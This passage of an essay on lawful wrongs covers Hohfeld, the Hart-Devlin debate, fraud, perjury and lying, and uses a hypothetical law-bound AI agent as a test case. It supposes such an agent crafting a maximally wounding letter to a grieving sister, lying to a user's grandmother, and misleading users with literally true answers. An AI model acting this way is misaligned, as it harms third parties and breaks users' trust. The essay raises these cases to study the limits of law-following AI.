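# Lawful but harmful conduct: what the law permits, what morality forbids, and what a law-bound AI would be free to do

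## What it means for a wrong to be lawful

A lawful wrong is an act that is morally wrong but breaches no legal duty in the place where it happens. Suppose a man has fallen out with his sister, whose teenage son died in the spring. He asks an AI assistant to write her a letter saying that the boy was unhappy at home, that the rest of the family could see it, and that she has herself to blame for how little he spoke to her in his last year. The details he supplies are true, or at least he honestly believes them. The letter contains no threat and asks for nothing, and he means to send only this one. Assume that no law where they live forbids any of this. Anyone can still see, without a theory of ethics, that the letter is vile.

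Like the letter, most lying, betrayal, cruelty and exploitation is wrong, sometimes badly wrong, and no court can act on it. Legal philosophers have long argued about how far the law should follow morality. The question has recently become practical for engineers too, because legal scholars and computer scientists now propose building AI systems that obey the law. Whether such an assistant would write the letter depends on what limits it besides the law.

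### Liberties, duties and claims

"The law permits it" sounds like a verdict on the act, and it is a good deal less than that. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) showed that the word "right" covers several different relations between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry sets out his scheme, and two of its definitions matter most here. With φ standing for any action, they come to this:

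- A has a liberty to φ exactly when A has no duty not to φ.
- A has a claim against B that B φ exactly when B owes A a duty to φ.

Someone who finds a shell on the beach has a liberty to pick it up, since no duty requires leaving it there. An employee has a claim to her wages, since her employer has a duty to her to pay them. (Hohfeld's own word for a liberty was "privilege", which wrongly suggests a special favour.)

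To say that the man has a legal liberty to send the letter means only that no legal duty forbids it. He can have that liberty even if nobody approves and he has no decent reason to send it. The duties in the definitions can be legal or moral. In this case he has a moral duty not to send the letter but no legal one, and his sister has a moral claim against him that no court will enforce.

His liberty also puts nobody under a duty to help him. A friend could refuse to draft the letter without violating any right of his, and so could the company that runs the assistant, unless a contract requires it to help. Some liberties do come with extra protection. *Defending the Right to Do Wrong* defines a right to do wrong as a claim that others not interfere with one's wrongdoing, which is more than a bare liberty. A liberty can also be protected by an immunity, which means that someone else lacks the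 power to change one's legal position. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the US Congress cannot impose on citizens a duty to kneel every day before a cross. Both kinds of protection make an act harder to stop without making it right.

People often argue as if having a right to do something settled whether they should do it. Muñoz, in *The Right to Do Wrong*, a review of the legal scholar Mark Osiel's 2019 book of the same name, imagines telling someone to get a flu shot and being told that people may do as they like with their own bodies. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the person should get the shot, because someone can act within her rights and still act foolishly or indecently. Osiel's examples from American life include disinheriting a child on a whim, shirking debts through bankruptcy, collecting looted art and uttering hateful slurs. American law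 permits all of these, but common morality, by which Osiel means the moral beliefs that a community shares, condemns them.

### Harm and wrong

In private law, whether an act is lawful does not depend only on whether it does harm. As Ripstein (2007) points out in *As if it had never happened*, a trader who lures away a rival's customers harms the rival but commits no legal wrong. Few people would call this a moral wrong either, if the trader simply sells better bread. Someone who crosses a neighbour's lawn without consent commits a trespass even if they do little or no harm.

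On Ripstein's account, people's private rights protect them against injuries that others cause in certain specified ways, not against harm as such. So the sister could not win a lawsuit just by proving how much the letter hurt her. She would need a legal rule that makes hurting someone in this way a wrong, and by assumption there isn't one.

Morality also distinguishes harm from wrong. If the post office loses the letter, the sister suffers nothing, but her brother has still done something rotten. Lawful wrongs usually cause harm, and the harm is usually a large part of why they are wrong. But an act is a lawful wrong if it is wrong and no legal duty forbids it, whether or not it causes harm.

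### Where legal duties come from

Five bodies of law supply nearly all the duties that matter for this subject.

Criminal law is the part of the law that the state enforces by prosecution and punishment. Many crimes require a particular state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. If the man had threatened to publish his nephew's diary unless his sister paid him, he would have committed extortion in most places.

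Tort law deals with civil injuries, for which the injured person sues, usually for money. Its vocabulary of negligence, deceit and assault comes from ordinary moral life, and many judges and scholars regard tort law as common morality in institutional form. In *What Is a Tort?*, Ramakrishnan (2026) agrees that tort law expresses morality, but argues that torts are "pigeonholes", rough rules for picking out when one person ought to compensate another. This account rejects a popular view, which goes back to a 1928 opinion by the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo, that a tort is a wrong done to the plaintiff personally. Ramakrishnan argues that some torts make people pay for injuries they caused without behaving wrongly. If so, tort law differs from morality both in making some blameless people pay and in leaving out some wrongs that fit no pigeonhole.

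Contract law enforces duties that people take on by agreement. The parties owe these duties to each other, so an outsider hurt by the deal can seldom sue for breach. A brother's promise to be kinder is rarely a contract.

Fiduciary law imposes a duty of loyalty in certain relationships, such as lawyer to client or trustee to beneficiary. Much self-interested conduct that is lawful between strangers is unlawful for a fiduciary. Whether AI systems belong in this category is unsettled. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties. Treating chatbots as fiduciaries would shrink the gap for users, to whom the assistant or its provider would owe loyalty. It would do little for the sister, who isn't the user, unless lawmakers adopted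 a more ambitious idea from the same workshop and extended the duty to a group as broad as the general public.

Finally, consumer regulation governs how businesses deal with the public. The main American statute, the Federal Trade Commission Act, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Commission enforces it largely through civil actions after the event. Such rules can catch misleading sales talk that falls short of fraud, but they don't apply to private correspondence, such as a man's message to his sister.

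Countries differ in how these bodies of law fit together and in what they leave uncovered. Ramakrishnan contrasts the separate torts of the common law with the general clauses of European civil codes. Italy's code obliges anyone who intentionally or negligently causes "unjust damage" to pay for it. Italian lawyers count a loss as such damage only if it infringes a right or injures a protected interest, so even this broad wording leaves open which interests the law protects. Germany's code lists life, limb, health, freedom, property and "some other right" as protected. Criminal law varies as well. In England, sending a grossly offensive letter in order to cause distress is an offence under the Malicious Communications Act 1988, so the man in the example might be guilty of a crime there but not in a country with no such statute.

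An AI system makes this harder because somebody has to decide which country's law it should follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists places whose law might apply: where the system operates or has its servers, where its developer, deployer or user is located, and where the people its actions affect are located. If the brother lives in one country and the sister in another, the choice of law may determine whether the assistant can write the letter.

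### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, Fordham Law Review, 2025) is the best-known proposal for tying AI to law. It concerns AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on a computer as competently as a human expert, and it uses the legal term "principal" for the person or organisation an agent acts for. A law-following AI is an agent that is loyal to its principal but refuses to do anything illegal in the principal's service, even as a means of carrying out a lawful order.

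The article contrasts a law-following AI with what it calls an AI henchman, a loyal agent that weighs the penalties for breaking a law against the benefits. A henchman may still obey many laws. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would put the cargo at risk. He would speed if he stood to gain from it. A law-following AI would refuse the illegal act even when nobody could find out.

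The paper leaves open which laws such agents should follow, though it puts constitutional law, criminal law and basic tort law ahead of niche areas. It presents the case for following the law as strongest where agents exercise government power, and it leaves room for an agent to take some legal risk when the law is unclear.

They place the idea within AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave within constraints that humans choose, and distinguish three targets. An intent-aligned agent does what its principal intends. Value-alignment adds moral constraints, which usually come from the developer and which the principal cannot override. Law-alignment adds legal constraints instead. An intent-aligned assistant writes the letter because the man wants it. A value-aligned assistant refuses if its developer's values rule out gratuitous cruelty to someone in mourning, though another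 developer might think that adults should be free to write what they like to their relatives. A law-aligned assistant, which answers only to its principal's intent and the law, writes the letter.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to developers' values mainly because elected legislatures have more right to set limits than a technology company has. They acknowledge that law-following AIs would not be angels, partly because "many immoral actions are legal, often rightfully so." They also leave room for constraints other than intent and law, and for agents to do some moral reasoning of their own. But in a footnote they make a bolder claim, that law-following constraints "would solve most of the problems that value-alignment aims to solve." Whether that is true depends on how much serious wrongdoing the law already covers. To judge it, we have to go through the kinds of wrongdoing the law does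 not cover and see how bad they are.

### The law-bound agent

The law-bound agent is a hypothetical AI that serves its principal by any lawful means and has no constraint beyond the law. It obeys every law that would bind a human being in its place, including obscure laws and laws it could break undetected. It is a purer case than anyone has proposed, and its obedience is stricter than O'Keefe and colleagues ask for. This strictness ensures that any wrong the agent still commits results from what the law allows rather than from poor compliance.

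An AI bound only by law is a test case that nobody proposes to build. Kolt and colleagues, including O'Keefe, describe alignment to law as a "lower bound" that should work alongside other methods. Companies that sell AI assistants already train them on company rules that go beyond what the law requires.

The law-bound agent resembles neither of the two characters that the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described in 1897. Holmes wrote that anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else should look at it as a bad man does, who cares only about what will happen to him. A good man also finds reasons for his conduct in his conscience, both inside the law and outside it. O'Keefe and colleagues liken the henchman to the bad man. The law-bound agent needs no threat to make it obey, but unlike the good man, it has no conscience to guide it on matters the law doesn't cover.

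Human helpers are seldom like that. A secretary who gets the brother's request might refuse, stall, or suggest that he sleep on it. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues mention personal morality and fear for one's reputation among the things that keep human government officials within the law and that a merely intent-aligned AI would lack. The same restraints keep most people from most lawful cruelty. Osiel goes further and argues that informal disapproval is part of what allows the law to grant such broad rights. A law-bound agent would have these broad rights but would not feel the disapproval that restrains people from abusing them.

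To find out what a law-bound agent could do within a given kind of conduct, one has to ask what the nearest law prohibits, what falls just outside the prohibition, why that conduct is wrong, and what the agent could do to its own user or to a third party without breaking the law. A third party here is anyone affected by the agent's conduct who neither uses nor deploys the agent.

The laws that come closest to covering the letter prohibit threats, extortion, defamation and, in many places, repeated harassment. A single, private and truthful letter can fall outside all of them. Sending it is wrong because the man is using what he knows about his sister's grief to hurt her, for no purpose that could justify the pain. The law-bound agent could do much more than write down what he dictates. With access to the family's old messages, it could work out which sentence she would find hardest to forget,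 and it could advise him to post the letter so that it arrives on her son's birthday.

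## Why legal systems leave wrongdoing unregulated

A legislature that wanted to stop letters like the brother's could pass a law against them, as Parliament has done for England. Yet every legal system leaves unregulated a good deal of conduct that its own legislators would call disgraceful. Much of this conduct goes unregulated for practical reasons to do with evidence, police and courts. Philosophers usually focus instead on principles about which wrongs the state may rightly punish. Those principles matter, but they explain less than one would expect, and people who disagree completely about them can still agree about the practical facts.

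### Mill and the harm principle

The best-known principle comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society may use force against one of its members only "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good, physical or moral, is not reason enough. Friends may plead with a man who is drinking himself to death, but they may not force him to stop. Mill meant the principle to restrain public opinion as well as the courts, because he thought neighbours could be as oppressive as the police.

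Mill made harm a necessary condition for coercion, not a sufficient one, though people sometimes read him as allowing the state to ban whatever does harm. John Kleinig makes this point in a chapter that Burra (2018) reprints in the course reader *HUL 360*. Some harms are too small for the criminal law, and others don't suit its procedures. In one of Kleinig's examples, a man changes his mind on his wedding day and leaves his bride stranded at the church. He has hurt her badly but would not usually have committed a crime. Mill addressed such cases later in the essay, writing that someone who hurts others without violating their rights may be "justly punished by opinion, though not by law."

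So the harm principle doesn't protect the brother, because his letter does harm. Legislators who accept Mill's principle could consider banning the letter without contradicting it.

### Devlin against Wolfenden

Mill's principle had a major public test in Britain in the 1950s. An Act of 1885 had made sexual acts between men a crime. In 1954 the government asked a committee under John Wolfenden to review the law on homosexuality and prostitution. By then, more than a thousand men a year were going to prison for homosexual acts, according to UK Parliament's short history, *Wolfenden Report*. In September 1957 the committee recommended, by twelve votes to one, decriminalising private homosexual acts between consenting adults. It also recommended keeping prostitution legal but removing it from the streets as a nuisance to passers-by.

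The Wolfenden committee's reasoning came from Mill and, before him, Jeremy Bentham. History & Policy's *Wolfenden and Beyond* notes that Bentham had classed homosexuality as an "imaginary offence". In its most famous sentence, the committee wrote that there must remain a realm of private morality and immorality which is "not the law's business". It added in the next sentence, which gets less attention, that "to say this is not to condone or encourage private immorality."

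The English judge Patrick Devlin, in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959), denied that anyone could mark out such a realm. His argument has three premises:

1. Shared ideas, moral ones among them, hold a society together, and without them it falls apart.
2. A society may use the law to protect whatever it needs in order to exist, as it does when it punishes treason.
3. Immorality, even in private, can weaken the shared morality.

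If all three are true, there is no kind of immorality that the law may never touch. A man who gets drunk every night at home may hurt only himself, but if half the population did the same, it might harm society. Devlin saw no theoretical limit to the number of drunkards a society must tolerate before it may legislate. For the law's purposes, he considered an act immoral if any twelve people drawn at random, like a jury, could be expected to agree after discussion that it was.

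Devlin qualified this heavily in his advice to legislators. He said they should tolerate as much freedom as the integrity of society allows, act slowly because indignation fades, and respect privacy where they can. He thought adultery that breaks up a marriage did as much social damage as bigamy, but he would still have kept it out of the criminal law because a law against it would be too hard to enforce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, he considered gay sex immoral but supported decriminalising it, though readers often assume he wanted it to stay criminal.

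### Hart's reply

H. L. A. Hart, then professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, answered in a radio talk and later in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). Hart separated "positive morality", the moral code a group actually shares, from "critical morality", the principles anyone can use to judge such a code. Most English people condemned homosexuality, and that was a fact about their positive morality. But whether the state should imprison people for homosexuality was a question of critical morality, which a poll of jurors could not settle.

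Hart accepted the first premise in a modest form: no society survives without some rules against violence and some respect for honesty, promises and property. But Devlin's argument required society to depend on its whole moral code, including its rules about sex. Hart thought Devlin reached that claim by treating a society as identical with its morality at a given moment. On that view, if a country's moral views on divorce changed, it would cease to exist and a different country would take its place. Hart thought a change in a society's morality was more like a peaceful change of constitution than like treason.

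Whether the second premise holds depends on the society and the measures involved. Hart replied that if a society is devoted mainly to persecuting a minority, it may be better for it to fall apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is apartheid South Africa, which had no right to preserve itself by enforcing its racial code more strictly.

The third premise is a claim of fact, and Devlin offered hardly any evidence for it beyond a remark about what history shows. In the pages that Burra reprints, Hart gives it no more credit than the Emperor Justinian's statement that homosexuality caused earthquakes. *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality* (Cuypers, 2024) traces the claim to an assumption that morality is "a single seamless web", so that people who break the sexual rules will probably also break the rules against stealing and killing. Hart knew of no evidence for this and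 much against it. The example of the drunkards doesn't support the premise either. A country where half the population is drunk every night will have neglected children and wrecked cars, and a follower of Mill can count those as harm to others without mentioning vice.

Devlin was better at attacking Hart's views than at defending his own. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, judged that most readers would find the disintegration thesis beyond saving, but that Devlin went after Hart's views "with fresh vigor". One dispute was about consent. English law did not let a killer plead that the victim had asked to die, and Devlin thought that only a moral principle, the sanctity of life, could explain this. Hart replied that the law might be protecting people from themselves, and Devlin remarked that Hart had "mutinied". Hart's answer is coherent,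 but Mill could not have given it, because it makes a person's own good a reason for coercion.

### Feinberg's harms and Moore's wrongs

Feinberg set out a more careful harm principle in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, published in four volumes from 1984. He defined harming someone as setting back their interests in a way that wrongs them. By this test, a trader who wins a rival's customers with better bread has not harmed the rival. Feinberg added offence as a separate ground, so there can also be a good reason for a ban that is probably necessary to prevent serious offence to others and would probably work. In his view, harm and offence are the only good reasons for criminal prohibitions. An act's immorality alone is not a good reason, so the state may not ban a gladiator fight between volunteers in front of a willing audience.

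Adultery and broken promises meet Feinberg's test for harm fairly easily. A deceived husband may lose his marriage and much else he had built his life around, and his wife has wronged him. This makes it hard to use the harm principle to explain why the law leaves her alone.

Feinberg's definition, which counts setbacks as harms only when they are wrongful, also lets moralists argue that the wrong is what matters. The American legal philosopher Michael Moore takes this view. *Patrick Devlin, The Enforcement of Morals (1965)* (Lacey 2023) discusses the recent revival of the tradition his legal moralism belongs to. Moore's version doesn't rely on Devlin's fears for society. As a retributivist, he holds that people who culpably do wrong deserve punishment, and that giving them what they deserve is good in itself. If so, the state has some reason to punish every culpable wrong, and therefore some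 reason to make it a crime. On this view, harming people matters because it usually wrongs them, and what is wrong depends on moral truth, not on what people believe. Since gay sex isn't wrong, Moore sees nothing in it to punish or even to tolerate, even if it disgusts a jury.

This position is much stronger than Devlin's because it doesn't depend on evidence of social collapse. The doubtful step is inferring that the state has a reason to punish people from the fact that they deserve to suffer. Suppose that a man who betrays his friend does deserve to suffer for it. The friend can end the friendship and tell people why, but it takes a further argument to show that public officials have any reason to punish him too. Antony Duff, another legal moralist, holds that they have one only when the wrong is a public one. Moore says that even treachery among friends gives the state a reason to punish,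 but that other reasons defeat it. One of these is always present, since coercion narrows people's options and makes them less likely to do right by their own choice.

### Reasons a moralist can share with Mill

A follower of Mill and a follower of Moore can therefore both want the law to leave a treacherous friend alone, for overlapping reasons. Two cases show how widely those reasons apply. In the first, a married woman has an affair with a colleague and lies to her husband about it for a year. In the second, a man promises to drive a friend home from an operation but goes to a football match instead, leaving her to find a taxi. Hart noted that adultery had carried no criminal penalty in England since Cromwell's time, though it is still a crime in some countries and American states.

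Adultery and broken promises are hard to prove in court. Because adultery seldom has witnesses, English divorce courts for generations inferred it from letters, hotel bills and opportunity. They were sometimes deceived by couples who both wanted a divorce and staged an adultery, with a hired woman and a chambermaid to testify. A broken promise to a friend is even harder to prove. A court would have to decide whether "I'll be there" was a promise or just a friendly remark, whether the friend had released the speaker from it, and whether the speaker's excuse was good enough, when the loss might be only a taxi fare. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce a husband's promise of a monthly allowance to his wife. One of the judges, Lord Justice Atkin, warned that the country would need a hundred times as many small courts if such promises were binding. *The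 So-Called Hart-Devlin Controversy* argues that where the law has no suitable means of controlling conduct, it is better to leave an area unregulated than to adopt rules that nobody can enforce.

A law that nearly everyone breaks also lets officials choose whom to punish. Nearly everyone has broken a promise to a friend, so if promise-breaking were a crime, prosecutors could charge almost anyone they disliked. Adultery is less common, but complaints would come disproportionately from spouses in custody fights and people with political grudges, and the police would mostly catch people they were already watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the lack of any tolerably fair way to enforce an offence among the reasons that can defeat a moralist's case for it, and mentions the unequal effect of criminal law on different races. Juries are selective too. Devlin, who had watched many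 of them, observed that they dilute Parliament's decrees with their own ideas of what deserves punishment.

The strongest reason to leave adultery unregulated may be that enforcement would be intrusive, since the state would have to find out who is sleeping with whom. In *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a 1986 case about Georgia's sodomy law, Hardwick's lawyer Laurence Tribe argued that the question was not what Hardwick was doing in his bedroom but what the State of Georgia was doing there. This reason is weak for the promise, because the friend can show the court a text message. Privacy has also sometimes been a bad excuse. American police and courts long hesitated to enter the home, and men who beat their wives benefited. The legal scholar Jeannie Suk, who does not object to making domestic violence a crime, has found that enforcing the law is also intrusive. An order that keeps an accused man away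 from his partner can amount to a state-imposed divorce that the woman doesn't want.

Prohibitions also change the behaviour of people who have done nothing wrong. In 1961 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man named Shaw for conspiring to corrupt public morals by publishing a directory of prostitutes. Hart read the judges as defining the offence so loosely that it covered almost anything two people did together if a jury later thought it immoral. The publishers of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* had recently won an acquittal under a statute that let them argue for the book's literary merit. Hart pointed out that its merit would have been irrelevant if prosecutors had charged them with conspiring to corrupt public morals instead. Publishers who can't tell in advance what a jury will condemn print fewer risky books, including good ones.

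A law against adultery would have a milder effect of this sort, discouraging some friendships between married colleagues. A law against breaking promises to friends might do real damage. People would stop saying "I'll drive you" and start saying "I'll see what I can do", and friends could no longer rely on each other's word, which is what the law was meant to protect.

Sometimes a ban makes the remaining wrongdoing worse. Moore argues that laws against prostitution don't end it but restrict the supply to people willing to commit crimes, which raises prices and draws in organised crime. Devlin noticed that illegal abortion was dangerous largely because only unskilled people would perform it. Neither of the two cases here has much of a market for criminals to take over, although a law against adultery would help blackmailers.

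Another reason to leave some wrongs unregulated is that there is value in acting well without being compelled to. If the man collects his friend only to avoid a fine, she gets home but learns nothing about whether he cares for her. A husband whose wife stays faithful for fear of the police doesn't have what he wanted from the marriage. Hart went further, writing in a passage Cuypers quotes that valuing mere conformity, apart from its motives and consequences, "belongs not to morality but to taboo."

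This argument is strong where the motive is most of what the other person wanted, as in marriage and close friendship, but weaker for a patient outside a hospital who mainly wants a lift. A law against murder is worth having even if some people obey it purely out of fear, because the victim's life matters far more than the would-be killer's motives. Laws also don't spoil good motives in people who already have them, and most shoppers never think about the penalty for theft.

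Mill anticipated most of these reasons. He wrote that where legal control would cause worse evils than it prevents, a person's own conscience should "step into the vacant judgment-seat" and protect the people whom the law does not. The same reasons for leaving conduct unregulated may not hold for AI agents, since a law-bound agent has no conscience to do this.

### Waldron's right to do wrong

Practical reasons against punishing wrongdoing depend on circumstances. For example, one reason against punishing adultery would weaken if cheap surveillance made it easy to prove. Jeremy Waldron's article "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981) offers a more durable reason, arguing that people sometimes have a moral right to do wrong. One of his examples is a lottery winner who spends all his winnings on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. The winner ought to give, but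 it would also be wrong to take the money from him.

*Rights to Do Wrong*, Pomona College's teaching notes on Waldron's article, resolves the apparent contradiction with Hohfeld's distinction between liberties and claims. The winner has no moral liberty to refuse the charity, only a claim that nobody interfere.

Waldron argues that people have such claims because rights protect choices in the parts of life through which people make themselves who they are, such as politics, friendship and love. People can also do serious wrong in those parts of life. If rights covered only innocent options, they would protect little more than trivial choices, such as which flavour of ice cream to eat. The Pomona notes add that making the right choice loses some of its value if the wrong one isn't possible. That is true, but it is only a weak argument against criminal laws, which punish wrong choices and seldom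 make them impossible.

Critics reply that autonomy doesn't require wrong options. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of the good. A woman who can choose among many decent careers, friends and causes already leads an autonomous life, and the chance to be cruel adds nothing to it. This seems to be a sound objection to the idea that wrong choices are valuable in themselves, but it doesn't justify much state coercion, and Raz didn't think it did. He still defended a version of the harm principle because a prison sentence takes away nearly all of a person's choices, including the good ones. *Defending the Right to Do Wrong* concedes that the objections may limit how often autonomy supports such rights, and how much weight it gives them, but concludes that none of them shows the idea to be incoherent.

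Waldron's argument applies better to the affair than to the football match. Whom to love is about as central a choice as anyone makes, even when a woman's choice hurts her husband. But it is hard to believe that a man must be free to abandon a friend at a hospital in order to shape his own life.

### Silence and approval

None of these arguments makes the affair or the broken promise acceptable. Waldron's right to do wrong presupposes that the act is wrong, and Moore thinks that a treacherous friend deserves a punishment he will never get. Even Devlin, who gave the criminal law a larger role than any of the others except perhaps Moore, said that it was "not a statement of how people ought to behave". He quoted the elders of an African court, who told the parties to a family dispute that they could make a man divide his crops, but "we have not power to make you behave like an upright man."

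The debate was mostly about punishment, but the law can also refuse to assist conduct that it does not punish. In Devlin's example, the courts would not enforce the lease of a house let for immoral purposes, even though what went on inside might be no crime. Under some civil standards, judges go further and apply moral ideas directly.

When the law leaves a wrong unregulated, then, it is usually because lawmakers have judged that the state should not use force against it. Sometimes, though, they have overlooked the wrong or never encountered it before, and sometimes they have approved of it. For centuries, English law did not treat a husband who forced sex on his wife as a rapist, on the theory that by marrying him she had given consent she could not withdraw. The House of Lords abandoned the rule only in 1991.

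## Lies that are neither fraud nor perjury

A married woman who hides an affair for a year must tell her husband many lies, about late meetings and perhaps a conference she never attended. In most places none of them breaks the law, because there is no general legal rule against lying, only narrower rules against particular lies. The best known concern fraud, which is roughly lying to people so that they act in a way that harms them, and perjury, which is lying under oath. Each has several elements, and whoever brings the case must prove all of them, so a lie that lacks even one is neither fraud nor perjury, however nasty it is.

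### Fraud, one element at a time

In the common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that inherited it, a claim for fraud has five elements. The wording varies from place to place, but they come to this:

1. The speaker made a false statement of material fact.
2. The speaker knew it was false, or didn't care whether it was true.
3. The speaker intended the listener to rely on it.
4. The listener did rely on it, and was justified in doing so.
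5. The listener suffered a loss as a result.

Suppose a man selling a used car says it has never been in an accident, although he clearly remembers one. The buyer has no reason to doubt him and pays $4,000 more than the car is worth. That is fraud, but a small change to the story would make it a lie that isn't fraud.

A fact is material if it would probably affect a reasonable person's decision, or if the speaker knows it will probably affect this listener's. The seller's lie about having learned to drive in the car is almost certainly immaterial. If he calls the car "a lovely little runner" while thinking it a wreck, he has stated no definite fact. Lawyers call this puffery, meaning vague or exaggerated praise that courts assume no reasonable buyer relies on. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in a 1918 case about vacuum cleaners that there is some talk which "no sensible man takes seriously".

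In 2000 a US appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became misleading beside advertisements that made specific claims about sauce and dough. The rival chain that had sued still lost, because it hadn't shown that those claims affected what anyone bought. The usual excuse for puffery, that people discount sales talk, is weak when listeners don't know they are hearing it, as when they ask an AI assistant for advice.

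A lie never falls outside fraud for lack of the second element, because a seller who never knew about the crash was mistaken rather than lying. On this element, fraud covers more than lying, since it includes a seller who says the car hasn't crashed without knowing whether it has.

Some liars do escape liability under the third element, intent. Suppose the man tells the same lie at dinner to stop his mother worrying, and a guest who believed it later buys the car from its next owner. The man isn't liable for fraud because he wasn't trying to get the guest to do anything. Under the fourth element, reliance, liars escape if the lie fails, for instance because the buyer's mechanic has already shown her the bent frame. Courts may also refuse to help a buyer who believed something obviously false, so the most trusting people can end up with the least protection. Under the fifth, loss, a buyer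 who was deceived but lost nothing may have no damages to claim, although she can sometimes undo the sale.

Criminal law and consumer regulation require less than civil fraud does. The US Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that federal mail and wire fraud require neither reliance nor loss. They do require a material falsehood and a scheme to get money or property. Most lies outside money and trade therefore remain lawful. A law-bound agent could call its user's grandmother every Sunday and falsely tell her that he would love to visit but has to work, without causing her any loss that a court would recognize.

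### Bronston's Swiss bank account

A witness commits perjury under the main US federal statute by stating under oath, on a material matter, something the witness does not believe to be true. A lie told without an oath is not perjury, though lying to a federal investigator can be a separate crime. A lie about something irrelevant to the case is not perjury either, nor is an honest mistake. Testimony that is true but intended to deceive is harder to classify.

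Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. At a hearing, a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. This was also true, but he didn't mention the personal account he had kept in Geneva for nearly five years.

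A jury convicted him of perjury, and in 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. It held that the statute does not cover an answer that is literally true but unresponsive, even if the witness meant to mislead. The reason, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases* explains to prosecutors, is that the questioning lawyer is supposed to notice an evasion and press for the whole truth.

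Fraud law is less forgiving than perjury law, because a half-truth can count as a false statement. Other rules govern complete silence, which matters most in bargaining. If Bronston had given the same answer to a bank that was deciding whether to lend to him, the bank might well have had a claim. The Court's reasoning also depends heavily on the setting. The opposing lawyer knew that Bronston had reasons to hide things and could ask again. Someone who asks an AI assistant whether two medicines are safe together isn't in that position and shouldn't have to cross-examine it.

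### A right to lie about medals

A legislature might try to close these gaps with a broader law against lying, but in the United States the First Amendment, which protects free speech, would be an obstacle. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told people that he had played professional hockey, had been married to a film star and held the Congressional Medal of Honor. Gillman, Graber and Whittington point out in *United States v. Alvarez* that only the claim about the medal was illegal. It violated the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, whether or not the liar gained anything.

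In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about receiving military honours, unconstitutional, but for different reasons. Justice Kennedy, writing for four of them, held that falsity alone does not remove constitutional protection. According to Justia's summary of the decision, the government has to show a direct causal link between a restriction on speech and the injury it is meant to prevent. Kennedy feared that upholding the Act would let the government make lying a crime on an endless list of other subjects. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied a less strict test and objected that the Act covered lies told at home and among friends, where they may do little harm.

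Justice Alito, dissenting with two others, replied that the law threatened no valuable speech, and noted that even Alvarez's lawyer couldn't name a truth it would discourage anyone from telling. He seems to be right about this particular lie, which is easy to check and which hardly anyone has a good reason to tell. Kennedy's argument is about the laws that could follow, and it is stronger there, because officials who can punish any falsehood also get to decide what is false.

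Congress passed a narrower law the following year. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez*, it applies to people who lie about military service in order to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. The law still covers lies about medals, but it adds an element much like those of fraud. Alvarez had won a right to tell his lie, though Kennedy wrote that few people would find his statements anything but contemptible.

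### What is wrong with a lie that costs nothing

Many lawful lies are wrong because they hurt somebody. The grandmother's case is harder, since she may be happier believing that her grandson is at work. In *Speech Matters* (2014), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin offers an explanation that doesn't depend on harm. She defines a lie, in essence, as an assertion of something the speaker doesn't believe, made in a way that invites the listener to take it as the speaker's belief. We can't look into other people's minds, so we depend on what they tell us to understand them, and we learn much of what we know about the world the same way. A liar misuses that means of communication and gives others reason to trust it less, even if the listener sees through the lie.

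On Shiffrin's view, a lie is wrong before it has any effect on the listener. Fraud requires reliance and loss, which are effects on the listener, so it leaves out many wrongful lies. Shiffrin also doubts that deliberate lies deserve the constitutional protection *Alvarez* gave them, because liars aren't sharing what they think, though she sees other reasons to be wary of punishing lies.

One fib about a Sunday shift seems unlikely to damage human communication. The grandmother can more simply complain that her grandson has decided for her what she may know about her own family. Shiffrin's argument is stronger when millions of people consult the same speaker. If an assistant lies whenever the truth is awkward, none of its users can trust its reassurance, even when it is true.

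Bronston did not lie by Shiffrin's definition, because he believed what he said. But Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading people is generally no better than lying to them. In one of her examples, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor truthfully answers, "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy," but knows that he has since been killed. If it would be wrong to lie to her, it is hard to see how this careful wording makes things better, and if the deception is merciful, a lie would have been just as merciful.

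The usual defence of misleading, that the listener draws the false conclusion herself and so shares the responsibility, is weak outside the courtroom because the speaker chose the words to lead her to that conclusion. The defence is reasonable between opposing lawyers, and Saul makes an exception for courtrooms. An AI assistant that never stated a falsehood could still mislead its users as Bronston misled the creditor's lawyer, so developers who write honesty rules have to decide whether to forbid misleading as well as lying.

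### Kind lies

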